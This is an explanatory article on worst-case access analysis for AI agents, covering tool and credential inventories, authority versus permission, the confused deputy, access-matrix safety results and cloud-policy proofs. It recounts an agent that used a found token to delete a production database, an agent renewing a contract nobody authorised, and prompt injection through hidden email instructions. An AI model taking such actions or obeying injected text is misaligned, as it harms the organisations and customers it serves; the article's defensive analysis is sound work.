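# Worst-case access analysis for AI agents

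## The question, the agent and the argument for a bound

Worst-case access analysis is a way of assessing an AI agent before deployment. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can search a database, send a message, change a file or pay out money as well as write text. The analyst lists everything the agent can access and works out the most damage it could do with that access, regardless of its instructions or how well it usually behaves. The answer helps an organisation decide whether to deploy the agent and which access to remove first.

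The method is related to two older ideas in computer security, threat modelling and least privilege. In threat modelling, a team writes down what could go wrong in a system, who or what would cause it, and by what path. Least privilege is the principle that a user or program should have only the permissions its task needs.

In April 2026 an AI agent working on an unrelated problem found an access token on its user's machine and used it to delete a production database. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but the token allowed it to. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* names the customer, PocketOS, and reports that Railway recovered the data.

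### What an agent consists of

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The Forum provisionally describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user, and then separates the layers that determine what such a system can do in practice.

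An agent's model produces only text on its own, and other software acts on that text. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The model receives a description of each tool, which is a function that reads or changes something outside the model. To use a tool, the model emits a structured call, a short piece of text with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The host software executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next step. Surapani and colleagues count both reads and writes as tool invocations. A worst-case analysis has to do the same, because a read can expose a customer record to a stranger, and nobody can undo that.

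The software that does this connecting is the harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes it as the layer between the model and its instructions, context, tools and execution environment, which is the laptop, server or container where the agent's commands run. OpenAI warns that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it, and that a harness alone does not provide it. A harness that runs shell commands on a developer's laptop may therefore reach any file the developer can open, including one that contains a forgotten token.

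Credentials, the remaining part, are the keys, tokens and passwords that a system accepts as proof of permission. An agent can use a credential without holding it. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes such an arrangement at the company in *Zero risk isn't the job*. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the tokens for outside services never enter the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs. A proxy adds them to each request as it leaves. This prevents theft of the tokens, but the agent can still use them in any call the proxy allows.

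### How an agent gets access

Many services grant access through tokens for their programming interface (API), and one service's tokens may differ greatly in how much they allow. Railway has four levels of token. An account token gives access to everything in the account, across all its workspaces. A workspace token gives access to one workspace. A project token gives access to one project, and the user can narrow it to a single environment, such as the one for testing. The fourth level, OAuth, lets outside applications act for a user with permissions the user has explicitly granted. The token in the PocketOS case was an account token.

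In cloud platforms and databases, an administrator often attaches permissions to a role, and every program that holds the role has all of them. A tool can give the model a narrow function while running under a role with much broader permissions. For example, a function that fetches one customer's record may run under a role that can read the whole table.

File and network access are easy to forget because they come with the execution environment and nobody hands them over as a "tool". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts file permissions and network routes among an agent's effective capabilities, along with its credentials, tool endpoints, delegated tokens and any services that will act on its behalf.

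Agents also differ in whose identity they act under, and Clinton places Anthropic's deployments near the two ends of this spectrum. At one end, an agent has its own service account, with the least privilege that a single job requires. At the other, it works with an employee's credentials, and the employee answers for the outcome. Clinton thinks accountability becomes ambiguous in the middle, where an agent uses someone's delegated identity in systems that person is not watching.

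A system that receives a request must determine who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may do what it asks (authorisation). With agents, authorisation is harder than it looks because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the person who wanted the task done, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can go on. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, yet the organisation never authorised it to sign a contract. A worst-case analysis still counts the renewal as something the agent has permission to do, because a permission here means an action that a system will carry out when the agent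 requests it directly, whether or not anybody wanted it.

### Prompt injection

An agent reads a lot of text that its owner did not write, and a language model cannot reliably tell which text is an instruction and which is only material to work with. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it and treat it as instructions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types the malicious text into the system, from indirect injection, in which the text is in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. Its example of indirect injection is an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attacker does not need a password because the agent already has access to the inbox.

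Defences against prompt injection have improved, but some attacks still succeed. Clinton writes that attack success rates keep falling as models become more capable but are "not zero". VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* quotes a post about OpenAI's browsing agent, in which the company compared the problem to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Both companies sell agents, so neither has an interest in overstating the difficulty.

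### The question, and what it leaves out

Worst-case access analysis aims to identify the most damaging thing an agent could do with the access it has. It leaves out what the agent is trying to do and how likely it is to go wrong, which most people would want to know first.

A formula makes the second omission precise. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the way banks estimate losses on loans:

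expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

Blast radius here is how much an action can expose, such as a number of records, accounts or dollars. The probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of a harmful action at any one step and T is the number of steps before somebody reviews the work. If h is one in 10,000, a run of 100 steps has about a 1% chance of containing a harmful action, and a run of 10,000 steps has about a 63% chance. Worst-case access analysis drops the probability and keeps the other two factors.

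One reason to drop it is that nobody has a trustworthy value for h. Where prompt injection is possible, h depends on an attacker who chooses the text and can try again, so a rate measured against past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. As the arithmetic above shows, an error too rare to appear in testing can also become likely over a long enough run.

The other reason is that an action has the same effect whether or not the agent intended harm. The payment system pays the same refund whether the agent has misread a ticket, followed a stranger's hidden instruction or pursued some aim of its own. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, says that the underlying model determines the tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*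 (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, similarly holds that an agent's privileges "directly determine" the level of risk it can introduce, and advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. The claim about privileges is too strong if risk includes likelihood, since two agents with equal privileges can fail at very different rates. But the method depends only on the narrower claim that privileges determine how bad a failure can get.

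Because of this omission, the method gives the same result for a well-tested agent and a careless one if they have the same access, so it doesn't help in choosing between two models.

OpenAI's guide of August 2026 divides the answer into three notions. An agent's *reachable surface* covers the data and systems open to it, the actions it can take there, and every place it can send something. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible with enforced security controls in place. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. The guide applies these notions to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The reachable surface is broad, because the agent can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent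 can complete by sending. However, the agent can still read the records and might disclose them by another permitted path, so the blast radius may be larger than the approval step suggests.

The word "enforced" matters. An instruction in the prompt to leave certain records alone changes what the model is likely to do, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is blunt that such a warning removes none of the agent's capabilities. (The same work uses "blast radius" for whatever a mistake can reach before a new authorisation decision, which is nearer to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. Clinton uses it for scope times severity. Anyone comparing two companies' figures should check which they mean.)

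Clinton's team reviewed an agent that Anthropic built to help with security incidents. The agent had read-only access to production logs that contain no personal data, access to the messaging service Slack, and the ability to draft a document after an incident. In its reviews, the team asks about the untrusted content an agent takes in, the actions it can take, how well the team can observe those actions, and the agent's blast radius. The worst outcome they could construct for this agent was that some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a channel that was already locked down, which they found acceptable.

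### The shop agent

The shop agent is an invented example with the sort of access that a busy company might grant without much thought. An online shop with 40,000 customers uses it to answer support tickets. It has five tools and can use all of them without a person's approval.

| Tool | What it does | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Fetches a support ticket | Text written by strangers |
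| `look_up_customer` | Fetches a customer's record | Its database role can read every record |
| `send_email` | Sends a message | Any address |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back | Up to $200 a call, 60 calls a minute, no daily limit |
| `write_note` | Leaves a note on a case | Staff and other agents read the notes |

Suppose the shop has also instructed the agent to look up only the customer who wrote in and to refund only damaged goods. The analyst counts the two refund limits, because the payment system enforces them, but not the instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario, in which an attacker gets into a support-ticket agent through a poorly vetted component, moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, and obtains customer data and money.

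### The bounding argument

Even an incomplete list of what the shop agent could do is useful, since it may reveal a permission that someone can remove immediately. Many people also want the list to establish a worst outcome that the agent cannot exceed, so that they can accept the risk and stop worrying about what goes on inside the model.

Versions of that claim are common. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's new connection for agents has a set of predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Clinton advises companies that fear losing a production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools, since the agent will "never attempt an action that isn't in its tool list". He adds, though, that agents with a browser or a command line have more freedom. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) says that the sandbox in Codex CLI, a coding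 agent, "guarantees bounded damage", and gives this as the reason Codex CLI can have a fully automatic mode.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) turns the claim into mathematics, for agents that hand parts of their work to sub-agents. For each party p in the chain, the maximal blast radius is a set of resources:

BR_max(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p) }

S(p) is the party's scope, and R(S(p)) is the set of resources within it. At deployment, the infrastructure gives each resource r a score from 0 to 1 for the damage it could contribute. β_max is a ceiling on damage, and β_consumed is the part of it already used up. A party with a ceiling of 0.5 that has used 0.3 can touch only resources in its scope that score 0.2 or less. Down the chain, scope can only narrow and the used-up budget can only grow, so the set of resources a sub-agent can touch lies inside the set for the party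 above it. The paper concludes that if an attacker takes over a sub-agent, the scope and budget at that position bound the damage, but this theorem takes the assigned scopes and scores as given.

For an agent such as the shop's, the reasoning behind all these claims needs five premises.

1. The agent acts only through channels that its deployer gave it.
2. The analyst has listed every channel and the permissions behind it.
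3. The analyst has worked out the worst result of using them, singly and together.
4. The list still holds when the agent runs.
5. No person or program acts on the agent's output with permissions that the list leaves out.

So the harm cannot exceed the worst listed outcome.

For the shop agent, the first premise means that its five tools are the only way it can affect anything. The second means that the analyst has checked the database role behind `look_up_customer` as well as the tool's description. The third means that the analyst has considered sequences of calls as well as single calls. The fourth means that no one has added a sixth tool or raised the refund limit since the review. The fifth means that the staff and agents who read the notes don't act on them in any way that requires a permission missing from the list.

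The conclusion follows from the five premises, so anyone who doubts it has to dispute at least one of them. Any harm the agent could bring about is caused either directly by the agent or by another person or program acting on its output. If the agent causes the harm directly, it uses a channel it has received (premise 1), which is on the list with its permissions (premise 2), and the list is still accurate (premise 4). If another person or program causes the harm, the permissions they use are also on the list (premise 5). In both cases the analysis covers the result (premise 3), so the harm is no worse than the worst outcome found. If the analyst includes effects the agent could never produce, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. The argument does not depend on the model's training, its aims or an attacker's skill.

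## Permission and authority: what "could do" means

The bounding argument is about everything an agent could do, and the shop agent could cause a refund in two ways. It can call `issue_refund`, and the payment system will pay up to $200. It can also write a note claiming that the shop owes a customer $5,000, and a staff member who reads it may pay. The agent's permissions cover only the first refund, but its authority covers both, because authority includes every effect the agent can cause, directly or through people and programs that act on its output.

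### The access matrix

Security researchers record permissions in an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program that can act (a subject) and a column for each thing it can act on (an object). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Here is a small matrix for the shop, with an added finance clerk who can pay refunds of any size.

| | Support tickets | Customer records | Refunds | Case notes |
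|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none | none |
| Shop agent | read | read | pay up to $200 | write |
| Finance clerk | read | read | pay any amount | read |

No permission in the agent's row allows a $5,000 refund. To see that the agent could still cause one, the analyst has to notice that the clerk reads what the agent writes, and then ask how the clerk would respond.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate the distinction with a password file that Alice has permission to read and Bob does not. If Alice can send Bob messages and is willing to copy the file to him, Bob has authority to read it, even though his cell in the matrix is empty. The matrix is enough to work out Bob's permissions, but his authority also depends on how Alice behaves.

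Restricting a permission may therefore leave authority unchanged. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project folder, and identifies which of them three coding agents could bring about under 13 configurations. One agent, OpenCode, has a Build mode for doing the work and a Plan mode in which the main agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool. OpenCode could reach the same 537 outcomes in both modes, because in Plan mode it can still change files from the command line. Plan mode in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

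### The confused deputy

A person can also gain authority through a program that has more permissions than they do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which included the billing file. One customer, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

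Hardy explains why making the compiler check the file name would not solve the problem. Customers have good reasons to send output to other directories, and some may have legitimate access to the compiler's own directory. Banning writes to the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write.

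His solution is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and also carries the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for a file that the customer could already write to, so the compiler would not receive a file name that it could mistakenly open with its own permissions. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access only to those files.

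*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the matrix to define the confused deputy for AI agents as a case where the agent has a right over some resource but the user who gave the command does not. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent answers because it has administrative access to the personnel database.

With prompt injection, a person can give an agent commands without being a user. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) call language-model agents "confused deputies by construction". They argue that if an agent whose only task is to summarise an email also has tools for sending, forwarding and deleting, the only protection against instructions in a malicious email is that the model may refuse them.

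An agent is more exposed than Hardy's compiler. The customer at Tymshare could misdirect only the writing of debugging output, because the rest of the program was fixed. *Bounded Agents* points out that an agent's sequence of tool calls is not fixed in advance. The sequence depends on a context that includes untrusted text, so a stranger's text might influence how the agent uses any of its tools. In the shop's matrix, a customer has only the right to write a ticket. In the worst case, the customer's authority includes everything in the agent's row, so one ticket could lead the agent to email out all 40,000 customer records.

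Hardy's solution is also harder to apply to an agent. The compiler's programmers knew whose file each write went to, but an agent's model can't reliably identify whose instruction it is following. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore attributes the problem more to delegation than to injection, because an agent often receives more authority than a subtask needs and keeps it too long.

### The safety question

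An access matrix changes as people share files, create accounts and hand out tokens, so an analyst also needs to know which rights an agent might acquire later. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalizes this question. In its model, only commands can change the matrix. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

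Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting access matrix, could put a particular right in a cell that did not have it. Owners can usually give others access to their own files, so almost every system would be unsafe by this test. The analyst should therefore first remove from the matrix any subjects they trust not to give such access.

Sometimes it is easy to tell whether anyone could ever get a right. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li describe a system with one user, Alice, who owns one file. Only one command can grant the right to read, and it works only for someone who already has that right. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it.

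However, no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof relies on Turing machines, which are idealised computers. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that is always at one cell. Fixed rules determine, from the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues show that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

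1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which only the subject at the head's position has.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. The command checks for the right state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
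4. When the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject, so the tape can grow without limit.
5. The right that represents the final state can therefore appear in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state.

No algorithm can answer the safety question for every matrix and set of commands, because such an algorithm could also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

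Harrison and colleagues' result leaves open whether someone can prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a whole class of systems, though Miller and Shapiro complain that readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever settle the question. Harrison and colleagues themselves give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li found that the proof wrongly ignored deletions, and corrected it. If no command can create subjects or objects, the number of possible matrices is finite and an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known method may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

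### Take-grant

Another way to make the question tractable is to restrict the rules by which rights can spread. The take-grant model does this, and Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, showed how quickly a computer can then find the answer. The model represents a system as a graph, with a point for each subject or object and an arrow for each set of rights. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives its four rules:

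- **Take.** A subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that it has.
- **Grant.** A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right that the subject has.
- **Create.** A subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A subject can give up rights that it has.

If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass along a take or grant arrow between them in either direction. A connected group of subjects can therefore share every right that any member has. Whether a subject could ever obtain a right depends mainly on whether a suitable path leads to it, with extra conditions for paths that run through passive objects such as files. A computer can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create new objects without limit. However, the method applies only to systems whose rules fit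 the model.

Information can also spread when rights do not, and Bishop describes a second set of rules for this. Under one of these rules, information can flow from customer records to a stranger if the shop agent can read the records and write to the stranger's inbox. The graph cannot show whether this has happened, and Bishop's analysis assumes that every possible flow has.

### Why a limit is still possible

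*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, claims that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish. It concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk beforehand.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a result of this kind for agents that can run arbitrary programs. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. This agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes, and no algorithm can determine that in every case. If the agent's context and running time are limited, an algorithm can determine whether it is safe, but the problem is again PSPACE-complete.

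Franco and Gershenson's proof is about predicting which programs an agent will run. Worst-case access analysis needs only a limit on what those programs could affect. Suppose an agent can run any code it likes in a container that has no network connection and one writable folder. It may be impossible to predict what the agent will run, but if the container works properly, none of that code can change a file outside the folder. The conclusion in *SoK* is therefore too strong. It may hold for the probability of harm, but an analyst can still set an upper limit on the severity without knowing what the agent will do.

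Such a limit is conservative. As Miller and Shapiro explain, it can reliably rule out an effect or leave it as possible, but it can't confirm that the effect will happen. No general method can list exactly what an agent could do in every system. Anyone who claims to have computed everything an agent could do has either analysed a system with suitably restricted rules or produced an upper limit that may include effects the agent could never cause. Even when an effect is ruled out, that result applies to a model of the system. Bishop calls a model "safe" if the unwanted transfer is impossible in it, and calls a system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model.

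### Working out the closure

An analyst can find an upper limit by starting with the effects an agent can produce directly and adding whatever those effects make possible, round by round, until nothing new appears. The final set is called the closure.

Take a coding agent that has permission to write to a code repository. A build system fetches the code from the repository and runs it in order to test and assemble the product. The build system also holds a key to production, the live system that customers use. The agent has no key, and its cell for the production database is empty. The analyst applies three rules:

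- A party that can write to a place can control any program that runs what is there.
- A party that controls a program can use every credential the program holds.
- A party that can use a credential can do everything the credential permits.

| Round | New effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Write to the repository | The agent has this permission |
| 1 | Run commands in the build system | The build system runs code from the repository |
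| 2 | Use the production key | The build system holds the key |
| 3 | Change or delete production data | The key permits it |
| 4 | None | The procedure stops |

So the agent has authority to delete the production database, though it has no permission to touch it. In symbols, if E₀ is the starting set of effects and Eₖ is the set after round k, then

Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ ∪ {every effect that some rule produces from Eₖ}

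and the procedure stops when Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ. Every round before the last adds at least one effect and no round removes any, so a list of n possible effects takes at most n rounds. Once someone has written down the facts and rules, software can do the rest.

Now suppose the company requires an independent review. The agent can only propose a change, and the repository accepts it only after a person approves. The build system runs only accepted code, and the agent can neither approve its own proposals nor change these settings. The starting set contains one effect, proposing a change. The effects added in the first round depend on what the analyst assumes about the reviewer.

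If the analyst assumes that the reviewer will reject every harmful change, the first round adds nothing and the procedure stops. If the analyst assumes that the reviewer might approve anything, the first round adds an approved harmful change, and the next three rounds lead to the production data as before. Miller and Shapiro would call the larger result an arrangement-only bound, because it depends only on how the permissions are arranged. The smaller one is a partially behavioural bound, which also depends on how some of the parties behave. It is more useful, but it holds only if the reviewer rejects every harmful change.

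On either assumption, the agent can no longer reach production without another person's decision, so the review reduces what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, even if the reviewer is careless. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's Codex. With full access, Codex could bring about all 599 outcomes alone. In the mode that asks for approval, it could still bring about 597, but 279 of those required the user's approval.

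The review has this effect only if it covers every path. Many teams test a proposed change before anyone reviews it. If the build system runs those tests with the production key available, the agent can reach production without approval, and the closure is the same as if there were no review.

### Extra effects and missing ones

If the analyst doesn't know whether the production key also permits deleting backups, it is safer to include that effect. If deletion turns out to be impossible, the closure contains one extra effect that somebody spends time checking.

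Leaving out a real effect is worse. If the analyst doesn't know that the build system holds a key, the procedure stops after adding control of the build system. Because each round builds on the one before, the result omits both the key and the production data, and nothing in the result shows that they are missing. This violates the fifth premise of the bounding argument, because the build system acts on the agent's output with a permission that is not on the list.

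Iyer and Babu follow the same reasoning when they label tools by risk. They used the higher label when two annotators disagreed, because a label that is too high only adds an authorisation check, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

But false alarms also cause problems. An organisation may withhold tools an agent needs. Iyer and Babu measure this with an "over-block rate", the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the agent never received a tool it legitimately needed. Miller and Shapiro describe a problem for research. For about 30 years, formal analyses of access control assumed that every program was hostile. This was safe, but it led researchers to conclude wrongly that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as withdrawing a right after granting it. Programmers had already built capability systems that enforced these policies,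 using small trusted programs to control access.

Too many false alarms also make the result useless for deciding what to change. If the analysis assumes that anyone who reads an agent's messages might follow any instruction in them, nearly every agent in a company appears able to reach production, and the analyst can't tell which permission to remove first.

One way to shorten the list is to drop the connections that seem least important. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) does this when mapping influence between agents, by keeping only links whose score reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. But a link below the threshold may still be real, so this can replace false alarms with omissions. It is safer to remove an effect only after finding a fact that rules it out, such as the build system being unable to read the production key while it tests unapproved code.

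## Listing everything an agent can reach

The analyst needs to list everything the agent can reach directly before working out the closure. The easiest way is to follow a request from the tool, to the credential it uses, and then to the system that accepts the credential. After that, the analyst lists what the agent can reach without a tool.

1. List the tools and their arguments, including any tools that come built into the agent's software. For each argument, note whether the model or fixed code chooses the value. If a tool accepts any database query or shell command that the model writes, count everything the database or the shell would run.
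2. Find the credential behind each tool. Note whose identity it carries, where it is, when it expires and which other tools use it.
3. Find out what each credential permits at the system that accepts it. The name of a token or the documentation of a tool can mislead.
4. List the files the agent's process can open and the secrets in them, along with its environment variables, which are settings that often include keys. Any key that turns up goes back to step 2, even if no tool uses it.
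5. List the network destinations the agent can connect to, including internal services that trust any caller on the same network. Many cloud machines have a metadata endpoint, an internal address that supplies the machine's own credentials to programs running there. An agent that can fetch any address it likes may be able to get those credentials.
6. List what the agent can save in memory, and which later sessions or other users' sessions will read it.
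7. List the other agents it can call, hand work to or leave messages for, and then take the inventory of each of those agents as well.

Steps 4 and 7 can send the analyst back to the start, so the inventory is complete only when a full pass adds nothing.

OpenAI's guide recommends asking which services an attacker could affect with a stolen token. This is a good way to do step 3 because it focuses on the token rather than the tool's intended use. The analyst should also count everything a connected tool exposes, wanted or not, except what a control actually blocks.

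Who runs the harness affects how much of this a company can find out for itself. Its staff can inspect the files, keys and network routes if the harness is on the company's own machines, but they have to ask the provider if the provider runs it. In hybrid arrangements, a harness at the provider directs a connector inside the company's network, so an analyst who looked only at the provider's side would miss the internal systems behind the connector. OpenAI suggests requesting a threat model and past security audits from outside vendors before connecting to them.

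### The shop agent's inventory

For the shop agent, the first three steps produce this table. The second column gives the description the model receives, and the third gives what the tool's credential allows in the system that accepts it.

| Tool | Description | What the credential permits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Fetches the current ticket | Reading any ticket | Other customers' tickets |
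| `look_up_customer` | Fetches the record of the customer who wrote in | Reading all 40,000 records | 39,999 other customers |
| `send_email` | Replies to the customer | Sending to any address | Everyone who isn't the customer |
| `issue_refund` | Refunds damaged goods | Refunding any order, up to $200 a call and 60 calls a minute | Undamaged goods, repeated refunds |
| `write_note` | Leaves a note for the support team | Writing on any case | Other cases, and readers outside support |

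An agent may not get the full scope of a credential, because the tool's code might narrow it. For example, the code of `look_up_customer` could take the customer number from the ticket and ignore anything the model supplied. In the shop's version, the model supplies the number and the code passes it on, so the agent can fetch any of the 40,000 records, one call at a time. The code also passes on whatever ticket number, email address or order number the model supplies.

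The other four steps add little to the inventory. The agent's container has no readable secrets because the harness keeps the credentials outside it. The container can connect only to the services behind the five tools. The agent has no memory between tickets. It can influence other agents only through the notes they read, and each of those agents needs its own inventory.

If the analyst can't find out whether, say, the email key could also read the shop's inbox, they should enter "unknown" and treat it as a "yes" for now. They shouldn't leave the cell blank, because that would look like a "no".

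### Proving what a cloud policy allows

Step 3 is hard to do by eye in a large cloud account. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), policies determine what a role may do. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only if a condition is met, such as the request coming from a particular network address. Statements often contain wildcards, so a single line may cover millions of files. Broadly, AWS permits a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

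AWS built a tool called Zelkova that turns a policy into a logical formula. Backes and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. For a request r, which consists of a caller, an action, a resource and the surrounding circumstances, the formula has this form:

allowed(r) = (A₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Aₘ(r)) ∧ ¬(D₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Dₙ(r))

Aᵢ(r) is true if the i-th "allow" statement matches the request, and Dⱼ(r) is true if the j-th "deny" statement does. The analyst then writes a second formula, forbidden(r), for the requests that the role should never be able to make. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for a request that satisfies both:

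allowed(r) ∧ forbidden(r)

If the solver finds a forbidden request that the policy allows, the analyst gets a concrete example of unwanted access. If it proves that none exists, the proof also covers requests that nobody thought to test. The solver might also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

Suppose an agent that files invoices has a role that can read any file whose name begins with `finance/`, except those beginning with `finance/payroll/`. The company wants it to read only files whose names begin with `finance/invoices/`, so forbidden(r) covers every read of a file outside that folder. The solver might return a request to read `finance/backups/payroll-2025.csv`, because whoever wrote the payroll exception forgot the backups. A tester who also thought only of the payroll folder would probably have tried it, seen the refusal and moved on.

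IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service, reports resources that someone outside a chosen account or organisation could reach. It can also compare a proposed policy with the existing one by looking for a request r that the new policy allows and the old one does not, written new(r) ∧ ¬old(r). If no such request exists, the change grants no new access.

Unlike testing, a proof like this covers every possible request, but it accounts only for the policies in the formula. Several policies can apply to one AWS request. The role has one, the storage folder may have another, and the organisation may impose limits on both. A proof about the role's policy alone can miss access that the folder's policy grants. If the role has permission to switch to another role, the analyst also has to include what the second role can do.

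Conditions cause less trouble. The solver can try any network address or time of day, including ones that would never occur, so it may list effects that cannot happen in practice. But the proof also depends on forbidden(r) being written correctly, and it does not cover systems with their own permission schemes, such as a database's internal user accounts or another company's tokens.

The proof also doesn't cover the tool's code. If a policy allows a role to read the customer table, the proof establishes only that the role can read it. It can't show that a tool with a harmless-looking description reads the table and sends the contents elsewhere.

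### When a tool's description is wrong

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a program called a server offer tools to any agent that connects. The server supplies each tool's name, description and list of arguments, and the model chooses tools from these without seeing the code. The protocol doesn't check that the description matches the code. Researchers call a mismatch description–code inconsistency.

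Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, cite two studies to put the frequency at 10% to 13% of cases. The studies counted different things, so the figures don't form a single range.

The lower figure comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It found inconsistencies between description and code in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Among the 17,030 tools that had both a usable description and code, the share was 11.2%. Of the servers, 35% had at least one inconsistent tool.

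The upper figure is a share of servers and comes from *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compared the code of 10,240 servers with their general documentation, such as README files. For 1,393 of them, or 13.6%, the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code could do. The documentation for longport-mcp, which offered access to a stock-trading service, omitted the functions for submitting and cancelling orders. The documentation for zerops-mcp described read-only access to GitHub, a service for storing code, but the server also contained a function that changed user information.

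A function missing from a README may still be visible to the model as a tool with an accurate description, so Li and colleagues' figure doesn't measure how often a model would be misled. It is more relevant to an analyst who fills in the inventory from the documentation. Five of the 19 popular servers (those with at least 10,000 GitHub stars) fell below the 80% mark, although none fell below 40%.

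For worst-case analysis, whether a tool's description overstates or understates what its code does matters more than the total number of mismatches. The most common mismatch in Shi and colleagues' study was overclaiming, where the description promises something the code doesn't do. It accounted for 35.4% of the inconsistent tools. A tool that claims to search cloud files but searches only local ones makes the agent less useful, but an analyst who believes the description only lists an extra effect that can't happen.

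The dangerous tools are those whose code does more than their description says. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was described as echoing a message but also returned a secret key, and a "local" PDF converter that uploaded the file to an outside service. Undeclared side effects such as saving data, changing file permissions or sending information elsewhere made up 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 2.5% of all the tools examined. The total for dangerous cases must be higher, because the researchers counted undeclared functions separately.

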